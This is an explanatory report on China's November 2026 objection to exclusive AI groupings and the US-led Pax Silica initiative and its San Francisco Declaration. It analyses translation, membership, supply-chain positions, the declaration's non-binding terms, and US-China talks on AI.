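# China's call against closed blocs in artificial intelligence

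## What did Mao Ning say, and what prompted it?

China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each restricts what the other can buy from it. Washington limits sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2025 it also launched Pax Silica, an initiative with partner countries to secure the AI supply chain, which includes minerals, chip-making tools, chips, energy, data centres, software, models and transport. Beijing objects that such arrangements split the world into blocs, and presents itself as the advocate of open cooperation. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, made this objection on 16 November 2026, saying that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines in it or form exclusive groups.

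She was responding to the US State Department's announcement the day before, on 15 November, that ten Pax Silica participants had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure together. The Chinese news site Guancha listed the signatories in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) as the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, along with three Middle Eastern countries, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

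### The exchange

AI took up little of the briefing. Reporters also asked about an upcoming summit of the Chinese, Russian and US presidents, Chinese envoys in the Middle East and Japanese war crimes. The headline of the ministry's Chinese video page for the day, *毛宁：中俄美元首深圳会晤具有开创性意义* (2026), is about the summit. The question on the declaration comes last in the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

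The questions came from a Bloomberg reporter, who noted that the United States had signed an agreement with nine other parties on the AI supply chain. The reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between the Chinese and US presidents, and whether China would raise it there.

In a three-sentence answer, Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". She called on all parties to work together on developing and governing AI so that it better serves humanity's common welfare. About the presidents, she said only that "the two sides are in communication".

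Mao Ning did not answer whether the declaration would affect the meeting or whether China would raise it, and she announced no countermeasure. She also did not name the declaration, Pax Silica or the United States, so listeners had to infer her target from the question. Taken by itself, the first sentence of her reply is a general rule about how any country should behave in AI, so it also applies to China.

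She had been sharper four days earlier. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026), the BBC asked about a US espionage allegation involving the chip designer Nvidia, and how China would react if Washington tightened controls on technology exports because of it. Mao named the United States and told it to stop inventing spy stories "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions". Her reply about the presidents was almost the same as the one she would give on the 16th, that the two countries "maintain close communication".

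The softer tone of 16 November may only reflect the different questions. The BBC had asked about an accusation against China, and Bloomberg had asked about an agreement among other countries. The tone could also be read as tact, because China was about to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026* (2026) shows that Mao had listed AI among the areas where China hoped for practical results.

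### What translation changes

Two Chinese versions of the answer appeared in the press. The state broadcaster CCTV published one the same afternoon, and the financial news outlet Yicai carried it in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) about two hours before the time on the English transcript. Beijing Daily published a tidier version the next morning in *美国同9国签署了关于人工智能供应链的协议* (2026). CCTV's wording is looser, like speech, and is probably closer to what Mao said aloud, while Beijing Daily's is closer to the English. The two differ in small ways. In CCTV's version, for instance, AI should serve "all humanity", while in Beijing Daily's it should serve humanity's "common well-being". They agree on the important phrases, and both depart from the ministry's English in the same places.

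| Chinese (Beijing Daily) | Literal sense | Ministry's English |
|---|---|---|
| 中方一贯认为 | China has consistently held | "China believes" |
| 全人类共同财富 | common wealth of all humanity | "a shared asset of humanity" |
| 在这一领域 | in this field | no equivalent |
| 以意识形态划线 | draw lines by ideology | "drawing lines along ideological differences" |
| 封闭排他的“小圈子” | closed and exclusive "small circle" | "exclusive groupings" |
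| 人类共同福祉 | common well-being of humanity | "common welfare of humanity" |

The word 一贯 ("consistently") in the table marks the sentence as an established position that Mao was repeating. The English "China believes" leaves this word out, so someone reading only the English could take the remark for a new response to the declaration.

The Chinese word 财富 means wealth or riches, and speakers also use it figuratively, much as an English speaker might call a library a treasure. "Asset" is drier and closer to property, so it raises the question of who owns the thing and who may use it. The Chinese phrase puts more emphasis on benefit, as does Mao's next sentence, on welfare. Neither version is a legal claim, and Mao did not say that anybody must hand over chips or models. International law does have a doctrine of the "common heritage of mankind", which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies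 to the deep seabed, but the convention's Chinese text uses a different term for it (人类的共同继承财产, roughly "jointly inherited property").

"Shared" and "common" translate 共同 equally well, but "common asset" has the small advantage of preserving a repetition in the Chinese that the English transcript loses. The same Chinese word appears again in the phrase about well-being, where the ministry's translators chose "common".

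Finally, the ministry's English softens a complaint about a clique into a mild statement of principle. 小圈子 means "clique" and is somewhat scornful, while "groupings" is neutral and leaves out 封闭, "closed". Other state outlets keep more of the original tone. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) uses "exclusive small circle".

Official translation varies even within one news agency on one day. On 5 June 2026 Mao said that AI is not 大国的专利, as Sun and Dong of the state news agency Xinhua reported in *外交部：人工智能不是大国专利 更不应滑向竞争对抗* (2026). The noun 专利 literally means "patent" and figuratively a monopoly. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) translated the remark as AI "should not be owned by major countries", while its *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) used "is not the exclusive domain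 of major countries". The first is a demand about ownership, while the second describes who takes part. An argument about Chinese policy that depends on a single English noun, such as "asset", is therefore weak.

### How much a briefing answer counts

At the Foreign Ministry's regular press conferences, a spokesperson announces visits and meetings, then takes questions from Chinese and foreign media. The ministry publishes the transcripts. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 2, 2026* (2026) follows this pattern. Mao began with a state visit by the president of Gabon, and Xinhua asked a follow-up that let her expand on it. South Korea's Yonhap News Agency then asked about a North Korean missile test and a cryptocurrency theft that the FBI had blamed on North Korea. Mao gave a short statement of position on the test and said of the theft, "We are not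 familiar with that."

Spokespeople often give non-answers like this one when they do not want to discuss something. On 13 November, for example, Mao answered another question about the espionage allegation by saying that China had already made its position clear. On 16 November she could have given only the line about communication between the two sides. She put two sentences about AI before it, so the ministry evidently wanted them on the record.

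The content of Mao's statement came from President Xi Jinping, who spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, relayed the speech to reporters at that day's briefing, as the bilingual transcript *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年7月17日)* (2026) records. Xi's theme was that developing and governing AI should be a global effort, and he repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security, according to Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Mao's second sentence in November condensed that theme. A week after Mao's briefing, Zhang Mengran, a writer for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeated the line almost word for word in the commentary *正听* (2026), introduced it as something the ministry had "reiterated", and openly directed it at the declaration.

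A spokesperson's answer is thus good evidence of the Chinese government's official position, but poor evidence of what the government will do. Mao's answer changed no export rule and opened no market, and it does not bind any Chinese ministry or company. The evidence of whether China treats AI as a common asset is in its laws, its licences and its companies' conduct.

### Who holds what in the AI supply chain

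An exclusive group in AI would matter much less if every country could build the technology alone. At present, no country can handle every step itself, from mining the materials for chips to training the finished model.

The chain starts with minerals, where China is strongest. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and precision equipment. Guancha, citing the Financial Times, described the declaration as Washington's latest attempt to depend less on the parts of the chain that China controls, especially rare earths.

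The Dutch company ASML leads in advanced lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the other chipmaking equipment. Guancha also points to Germany, for its industrial automation, precision manufacturing and key components. The Dutch and German roles are a large part of why European signatures are worth having. The Netherlands and Germany were not among the first ten signatories, though the Financial Times expected both to sign within the week, along with Sweden and the European Commission.

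American companies, especially Nvidia, design the leading AI processors, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. South Korean firms lead in the fast memory used alongside them. China's own chip designers and factories are growing but trail in the most advanced technology. Zhang cites a June 2026 Associated Press investigation that found US export controls were helping Chinese chipmakers and eroding Nvidia's advantage in China.

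Finished chips go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. The United States has more compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. China generates more than twice as much electricity, so power is less likely to hold it back. Moving goods between all these places also requires ports, shipping and logistics. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who speaks for the declaration, told the Financial Times that the technology for designing a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may each be in a different country.

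Models are the last stage of the chain. In late 2026 the strongest publicly released models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's best are some months behind, but China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer or a whole country, but it cannot stop people from running an open-weight model they have already downloaded. China's talk of a common asset therefore has some substance for models, but less for minerals, because a government can stop a shipment at the border.

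The value of a position in the chain depends more on how fast others could replace it than on its size. A country with a small share of world output can still halt production elsewhere if it alone makes a necessary part. Both powers hold such positions, and each is vulnerable to the other's.

### Three tests of closure

Mao used the words "closed" and "exclusive" but did not say what a group must close off to fit that description. There are at least three possibilities, and a group may be open in one respect and closed in another.

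The most visible kind of openness concerns membership, meaning who may join and who decides. A group is open in this sense if it publishes conditions that any country could meet. It is closed if the existing members pick whom they like, or if the conditions exclude a country for what it is rather than what it does. Mao's complaint about ideological lines is about membership because it concerns the grounds for selection. Zhang's remark that taking part in AI governance should not become a privilege that a few countries hand out is also about membership. A group's size does not show whether it is open, since it can grow from ten members to forty and still give a particular country no way to join.

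Denial concerns what outsiders lose. Nearly every club reserves something for its members, such as early information or joint funding, which leaves outsiders no worse off than before. Outsiders do lose when members withhold goods that they could previously buy. Members usually do this through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of a product or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Zhang's version of the complaint is that countries with strong technology should not turn their advantage into a barrier to other countries' development. Applying this test requires knowing which goods the members withhold, from whom, and whether the buyer can find a substitute. It also requires separating what the group does from what a member does by itself. For example, US controls on chips for China date from 2022, three years before Pax Silica existed, and would remain if the initiative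 dissolved.

The third question is whether members may still trade, do research and sign agreements with countries that stay out. The European Union admits only European states, yet its companies sell to the whole world. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated Cold War export controls until 1994, was far more restrictive, because members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries. Zhang's warning about pushing China out of supply chains bears on this question, since the members' own companies would lose the Chinese market. The question probably matters most to a country deciding whether to sign. A Pax Silica member gives up little if it can still sell to China, run Chinese models and join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the international body that China founded, but if it has to stop doing those things,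 it has joined a bloc, however many other countries have joined too.

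## What does the San Francisco Declaration require, and how closed is Pax Silica?

The San Francisco Declaration requires very little that a court or another government could enforce. Its ten signatories agreed on what kinds of technology and infrastructure they want to protect, promised to enforce the rules they already have, and proposed five working groups. They agreed on no list of goods to withhold and no ban on trade with China, which the declaration does not name. Pax Silica is closed mainly in its membership, because the United States picks its partners and the founding text sets no conditions that a country could meet to join. So far it does much less to deprive outsiders or to restrict members' dealings with them, though the declaration's broad wording gives the United States room to ask for more.

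### How the membership grew

Seven countries signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington on 12 December 2025. The statement of about 450 words describes their common interest in reliable AI supply chains and has no entry conditions, budget or procedure for leaving. Most of the seven were close American allies, and Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, called them Washington's new AI "inner circle".

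Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India signed in February during an AI summit in New Delhi. The largest group joined around a second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington in June. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists ten newcomers from that week, which brought the total number of signatories to 24. By August there were 25, according to the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026).

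| When they signed | New signatories of the original declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Sweden and two others | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
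| By August 2026 | One more | 25 |

Published counts differ because some writers include governments that took part without signing. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, attended the first summit as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The EU has since signed, and Canada has not. Taiwan's position is less clear. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan". *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that formed the alliance, although neither was one of the seven original signatories.

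In June governments could also sign a looser text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, as MLex reported in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Thirty-five economies signed it, so at least ten of them had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Counting 35 countries in Pax Silica confuses the two documents.

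The San Francisco Declaration's list of signatories is the shortest of the three. The seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed it at what the US State Department called a "Founders Retreat". Fifteen of the 25 governments behind the original declaration did not sign. Some early reports named only nine signatories. Open Magazine, which drew on the Financial Times's interview with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who convened the retreat, left out Singapore, which is on the State Department's list. The common phrase "nine partners" adds to the confusion because it excludes the United States.

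Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days of the ceremony, but by early December there appears to have been no announcement that any of them had.

### What the ten governments agreed

Much of the San Francisco Declaration expands on one sentence in the first declaration. In December 2025 the signatories wrote that they understood the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The November text defines both terms, which the first declaration had left undefined, and the State Department said that the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to the Indian news agency ANI's report in Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

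The term "sensitive technologies" covers goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to the supply chain. It includes technologies that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or put national and economic security at risk, if those actors stole them, obtained them illegally or acquired them in some other way.

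This definition is broad because it sets no technical thresholds. A government's export control list usually describes products by their technical performance, so that an exporter can look up whether a chip needs a licence. The reference to economic leverage also extends the definition well beyond weapons and the most advanced chips. A plant that refines an ordinary industrial metal could qualify if losing it would let another country dictate supplies or prices.

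The phrase "hostile actors" does not specify a country, and it could cover a criminal gang, a company that buys technology on a government's behalf, or the government itself. The signatories probably disagree about who is hostile. The United States regards China as its main rival in AI, while the United Arab Emirates increasingly engages with China in developing its own AI capacity, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted.

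"Critical infrastructure" covers ports, terminals, transport networks, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption, damage, hostile control and the exposure of data. A port that works well could therefore still be a concern because of who runs it, or because its records show which factory is buying which equipment.

On trade, the signatories agreed that they need to deal with economic coercion, interrupted supplies and "non-market policies and practices". Economic coercion means using trade to force political concessions, for instance by cutting off a necessary material. Helberg spoke about this when India joined in February, and Lokmat Times quoted him in its headline, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Non-market practices include heavy state subsidies. The first declaration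 also mentions overcapacity and dumping, which means selling exports below a fair price. The United States and the EU regularly make all of these complaints about China, so leaving its name out of the text is a diplomatic formality. The signatories agreed that they should reduce excessive dependencies by diversifying their suppliers, but they didn't specify what the others would do if one of them were cut off.

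The enforcement clause calls for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control". The word "national" limits the clause considerably, because each government enforces its own law and a signatory with weak export controls can keep them.

The working groups are only proposals so far. One would deal with "pro-innovation" policy, following on from June's statement on AI regulation, and another with the adoption of AI in major industries. A third would coordinate supply chains from end to end. A fourth would work on what the signatories call safe harbours and supply chain security hubs. The group on security and resilience seems the natural place for members to discuss common restrictions on China, if they ever want them.

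None of these clauses appears to be legally binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation, with no new tariffs, trade prohibitions or treaty-like obligations. The Chinese news site Guancha, which had a strong incentive to make the text look threatening, also reported that the signatories had set up neither a common control list nor a binding system of export restrictions against China. The European Commission had similarly called the first declaration a political statement.

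A text without legal force can still matter. CoCom, the Cold War export committee, had no treaty either, but its members kept detailed lists of restricted goods and met regularly to decide on exceptions. Pax Silica has no such lists yet, and the most important thing to watch is whether its working groups start drafting them.

### The term "Super Intelligence" and Europe's missing signature

The declaration refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" supply chains. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The Trump administration uses the term much more loosely, for a technology whose supply chain already includes ports, power grids and chip factories.

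The European Commission wanted a note explaining that it understood the term to mean artificial intelligence, according to Euronews reporting that Guancha relayed. The EU has a detailed law on artificial intelligence, and a second term with no legal definition could create doubt about how it relates to that law. The final text includes such a footnote, which applies to "some participants". The Commission seems to have obtained the footnote without signing the document.

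The EU missed the ceremony because its member states authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November and had not finished coordinating among themselves four days later. The delay stemmed from disagreement over the definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, which some member states found too broad. They asked for objective criteria because they feared that Washington would decide case by case what counted as sensitive and then press its allies to restrict it.

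They had in mind a rule on AI chips, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, that the Biden administration issued in its last days. It sorted countries into classes with different access to advanced processors. Several EU members were put in a less favoured class than their neighbours, which would have caused trouble in the EU's single market. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect.

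The EU's willingness to sign the earlier text fits this explanation. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission announced that it had signed on 25 June, citing better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. France was already opposed. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The November text gave more grounds for such objections because it replaced general phrases with definitions.

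### One machine, three signatories

Suppose an Israeli company designs a machine that inspects silicon wafers for defects, a factory in Singapore builds it, and the machine is shipped through a port in the United Arab Emirates. All three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Israel's part of the problem is protecting the design files, the software and what the engineers know. Its government would be expected to use Israeli law to stop anyone from stealing the files or obtaining them through a front company. It might also examine a foreign bid for the company, because the signatories of the first declaration said they wanted to improve investment security.

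Singapore has the factory and the components, which count as manufacturing capability and production inputs. Its officials would check the export against Singapore's own rules and ask who will end up using the machine. If an important part came from a single foreign supplier, the diversification clause would encourage Singapore to help the manufacturer find a second supplier.

The United Arab Emirates, which has the port, would be expected to protect the terminal and its computer systems from sabotage and data leaks. It would also have reason to look for crates whose papers give a false destination, since a transit port is a good place to divert sensitive goods.

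So far the three governments want roughly the same thing, and the declaration may help them share warnings. The declaration is much less useful if the buyer is openly a Chinese chip factory. Singapore would apply its own law and could approve the sale. Israel might object, and the United States probably would if the machine were advanced, but neither could point to a common list or call a vote. Washington would have to persuade Singapore or rely on its own export controls, which can cover some foreign-made goods containing American technology. American officials could quote the declaration's line that safeguarding these technologies is "a shared endeavour", but the declaration would give them little other help.

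Something similar has already happened with the first declaration, which the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed on 23 June. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that his government was lobbying in Washington that same week against a bill that would let the United States block some sales to China by the lithography company ASML. The Dutch evidently did not think that joining Pax Silica obliged them to accept American restrictions. The bill also shows that Washington was not relying on Pax Silica to secure them.

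### Money, cargo checks and a hub in the Philippines

Pax Silica has some projects as well as texts, but it is hard to tell how much money has been paid out. On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It hoped private investors and other governments' sovereign wealth funds would add to this. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reviewed public records but could not establish how much of the sum Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be small in an industry where one advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

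The cargo project is more specific. In August the State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, so that nobody could alter a cargo record unnoticed, and use AI to estimate which shipments were risky. Qualifying cargo would pass through faster. Bidders had eight days to apply for awards of up to $50 million each, but the official listing gave the programme's total funding as zero. Bureaucracy Times thought this discrepancy needed explaining but did not treat it as evidence of wrongdoing. By mid-November it had found no confirmed winner.

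If it works, this system could affect outsiders more than anything in the declaration does. Somebody would have to decide which companies count as trusted shippers, and the rest would wait longer at the port. Under the proposal, national customs officials would still make the legal decision on each cargo. Several practical matters remain unsettled, including who may see the commercial data and how a company could correct a mistaken risk score.

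The most visible project is a planned industrial hub in the Philippines that would include AI data centres. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) gives its size as about 3,000 football fields, or roughly 1,600 hectares if these are American football fields. Tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against the hub and the initiative, some of them outside the US embassy in Manila in August. *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (Focal News, 2026) reports that cities in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the ten governments met, were also moving to pause data centre construction.

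Diplomats discuss supply chain security in terms of trusted partners and resilient infrastructure, but the protests show that a hub also needs land, electricity and the consent of people who live nearby. The Philippines has the largest local dispute over Pax Silica but is not one of the ten signatories of its newest text, the San Francisco Declaration.

A US Senate committee also wants to know more about Pax Silica, and in its notes on the 2027 budget it calls for a State Department strategy covering it. The notes are weaker than a law, and a broad strategy might not reveal who receives the money.

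### How closed it is

The record on membership is mixed. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, so it is open to at least some new members. It also doesn't select them by political system. Its signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies without competitive national elections, and Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state with close ties to both Russia and China. Mao Ning's objection to "ideological" lines therefore fits Pax Silica badly, at least if ideology means democracy against autocracy.

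Her complaint that the group is exclusive is better supported. The first declaration refers to "trusted partners" and the second to "aligned partners", but neither sets out what a government must do to become one. The closest thing to a condition is the first declaration's mention of suppliers "committed to fair market practices". China could in theory change its subsidies and claim to meet that standard, but there is no procedure for making the claim and no body to judge it. Even friendly countries can remain outside for no stated reason. Canada, a US ally with a large mining industry, attended the first summit but had still not joined after the second.

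China's case against the group is weakest where it claims that the group denies China technology. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain", but no clause creates a blockade, and the American controls on chips for China are separate from the group. The main promise within the group is about supply. Members of the first declaration said they would try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals to models. The Carnegie Endowment called this a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rationed chips even to friendly countries, and noted that the new offer had no licensing requirements "yet".

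That "yet" is a fair warning, because members could eventually get chips without a licence while others wait for one. Outsiders would then be worse off than members, though not necessarily worse off than before. For outsiders to lose something they now have, members would have to start withholding goods together. The call for stronger enforcement could lead to that, but on present evidence it has not.

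Members also remain free to deal with outsiders. Neither declaration bars them from selling to China, using Chinese models or joining other organisations, and some signatories already have ties to both camps. The texts do encourage members to gradually change whom they buy from. The first declaration refers to building "trusted information networks", including cables and data centres, and to reducing dependence on unreliable suppliers. A member that followed this advice would probably buy less Chinese equipment, so Chinese firms would lose business even without a ban. But most governments, including China's, diversify their suppliers for ordinary reasons. Calling this closure would be a stretch unless members exclude Chinese bidders regardless of price or security record.

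### Isolating China or competing with it

When Pax Silica began, the US government called it "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", in a statement carried by the Indian news site LatestLY. Helberg, who runs the initiative, has talked more openly about rivalry. At a briefing for foreign reporters, covered in the Kyiv Post article *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, he said the AI race requires both innovation and diffusion, meaning the spread of American technology abroad. He also defended the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China.

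These positions conflict less than they seem to. Approving chip sales to China suggests that the United States does not want to isolate it. But "positive-sum" describes relations among Pax Silica's members. With China, the aim is to reduce the leverage the country gets from supplying things others need. In its account of the launch, as relayed by NE Global, the State Department praised Pax Silica for "building coalitions, shaping markets, and advancing national interests". Beijing can reasonably conclude that the initiative is directed against its interests, even if nobody intends to cut China off.

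Several Western critics worry less that Pax Silica is too closed than that it will achieve too little. In *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the coalition a novel attempt to compete with China, but notes that it is not the first such attempt and asks whether it will work. It also finds some irony in the name, since *pax* means "peace". The Elcano analysis places Pax Silica in a line with the Pax Romana, Britannica and Americana, each a peace on the strongest power's terms.

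*Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, published by ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank, argues that the initiative should build on existing arrangements. These include the Minerals Security Partnership, in which 14 countries and the EU work together on critical minerals, the mineral projects of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia), and the technology programme of the AUKUS defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The concern is sensible, because a new forum that ignores existing ones mostly adds more meetings. The proposed working group on supply chains might connect some of these efforts, but the governments have not yet shown that it will.

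Bean, writing for the same think tank, collects the other common objections, which are that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits. He acknowledges these criticisms but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. On the first point, a binding treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and India or the United Arab Emirates might never have signed one that limited their dealings with China. The loose text is a large part of the reason it has 25 signatures, but it also makes a signature a poor guide to what a government will do when Washington asks it to turn down a Chinese customer.

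Elcano's criticism is closest to the Chinese one. Elcano sees Pax Silica as an attempt to draw a "political and material perimeter" and argues that Europe is in a weak position to respond, because the EU lacks a coherent semiconductor policy and a divided Europe is easier for Washington to manage. Ding Chun, a scholar of Europe at Fudan University in Shanghai, went further in the Global Times article, warning that Europe could face American rules applied beyond American borders and pressure to buy American products. Neither declaration requires Europe to accept such rules or buy American products, although the United States can press for both without a declaration.

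The EU's conduct since then partly answers Elcano. It signed the first declaration as a bloc, alongside several of its members, and got wording into the second before agreeing to sign. Its members could also hold out for clearer definitions because Washington wants ASML and German precision manufacturing in the group. If the Commission signs, the terms it gets for "sensitive technologies" will be a better measure of Europe's influence than the footnote on "Super Intelligence".

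## Did the declaration affect US–China talks on AI?

The San Francisco Declaration had no visible effect on the talks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, four days after the signing, and discussed AI much as US officials had said they would. Neither government mentioned the declaration in its account of the meeting. China may have complained privately, but it does not appear to have postponed or cancelled anything because of the declaration.

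### How the AI dialogue began

US and Chinese officials had last held government talks on AI in May 2024. Later that year Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little else followed. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, called the period a two-year freeze.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed this on 19 May. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together so that AI would serve the "common welfare of the international community". Mao Ning ended her remarks on AI in November with almost the same phrase, which suggests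 that she was using stock wording. Guo's reasoning is slightly at odds with her objection to exclusive groups because he justified a dialogue between two countries by their power, but a channel for discussing risks takes nothing away from other countries.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan more narrowly. He said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Beijing had blocked the US company Meta from buying an AI developer founded in China. So the dialogue began amid disputes at least as serious as the one over the declaration.

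Bessent leads the American side, Quartz (2026) reported in July, citing a Reuters story about the plans. His counterpart so far has been Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also handles trade with the United States. They met in New York on 20 September for a day of trade negotiations that included AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about AI.

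For that meeting, the American side proposed an alert system through which each government could warn the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quoted Bessent as wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. They did so eight weeks before the San Francisco Declaration, so the declaration cannot have been the cause.

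Xi came to Washington later that week. According to a list the White House published afterwards, the two presidents agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

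The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI, as the San Francisco Declaration later did. Chinese officials have not used the term consistently, and both Mao Ning's answer and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting refer to AI.

The two governments had different aims for the dialogue from the start. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 28 September 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan, 2026). Trump had said before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

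### What the dialogue was supposed to do in November

Bessent set out American expectations for Shenzhen in a New York speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He had said in September that officials would also discuss procedures for reporting incidents in Shenzhen.

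It is unclear how many times the dialogue has met. The White House announced a "next" exchange, which implied that it counted the September talks in New York as the first. On 17 November, two days after the declaration, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as due that month. It also noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session. Either the presidents' own conversation was the promised exchange, or officials met without publicity, or the talks did not take place in November as planned.

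### What Xi and Trump said in Shenzhen

Xi spoke about AI on 18 November, the day before he met Trump, in a speech to business leaders at the APEC summit. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that he said large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" and many innovations had reached millions of households, and that he called on the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI. *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, quotes the main sentence, in which Xi calls for partnerships in scientific and technological innovation and deeper cooperation on the digital economy and AI, so that innovation produces growth.

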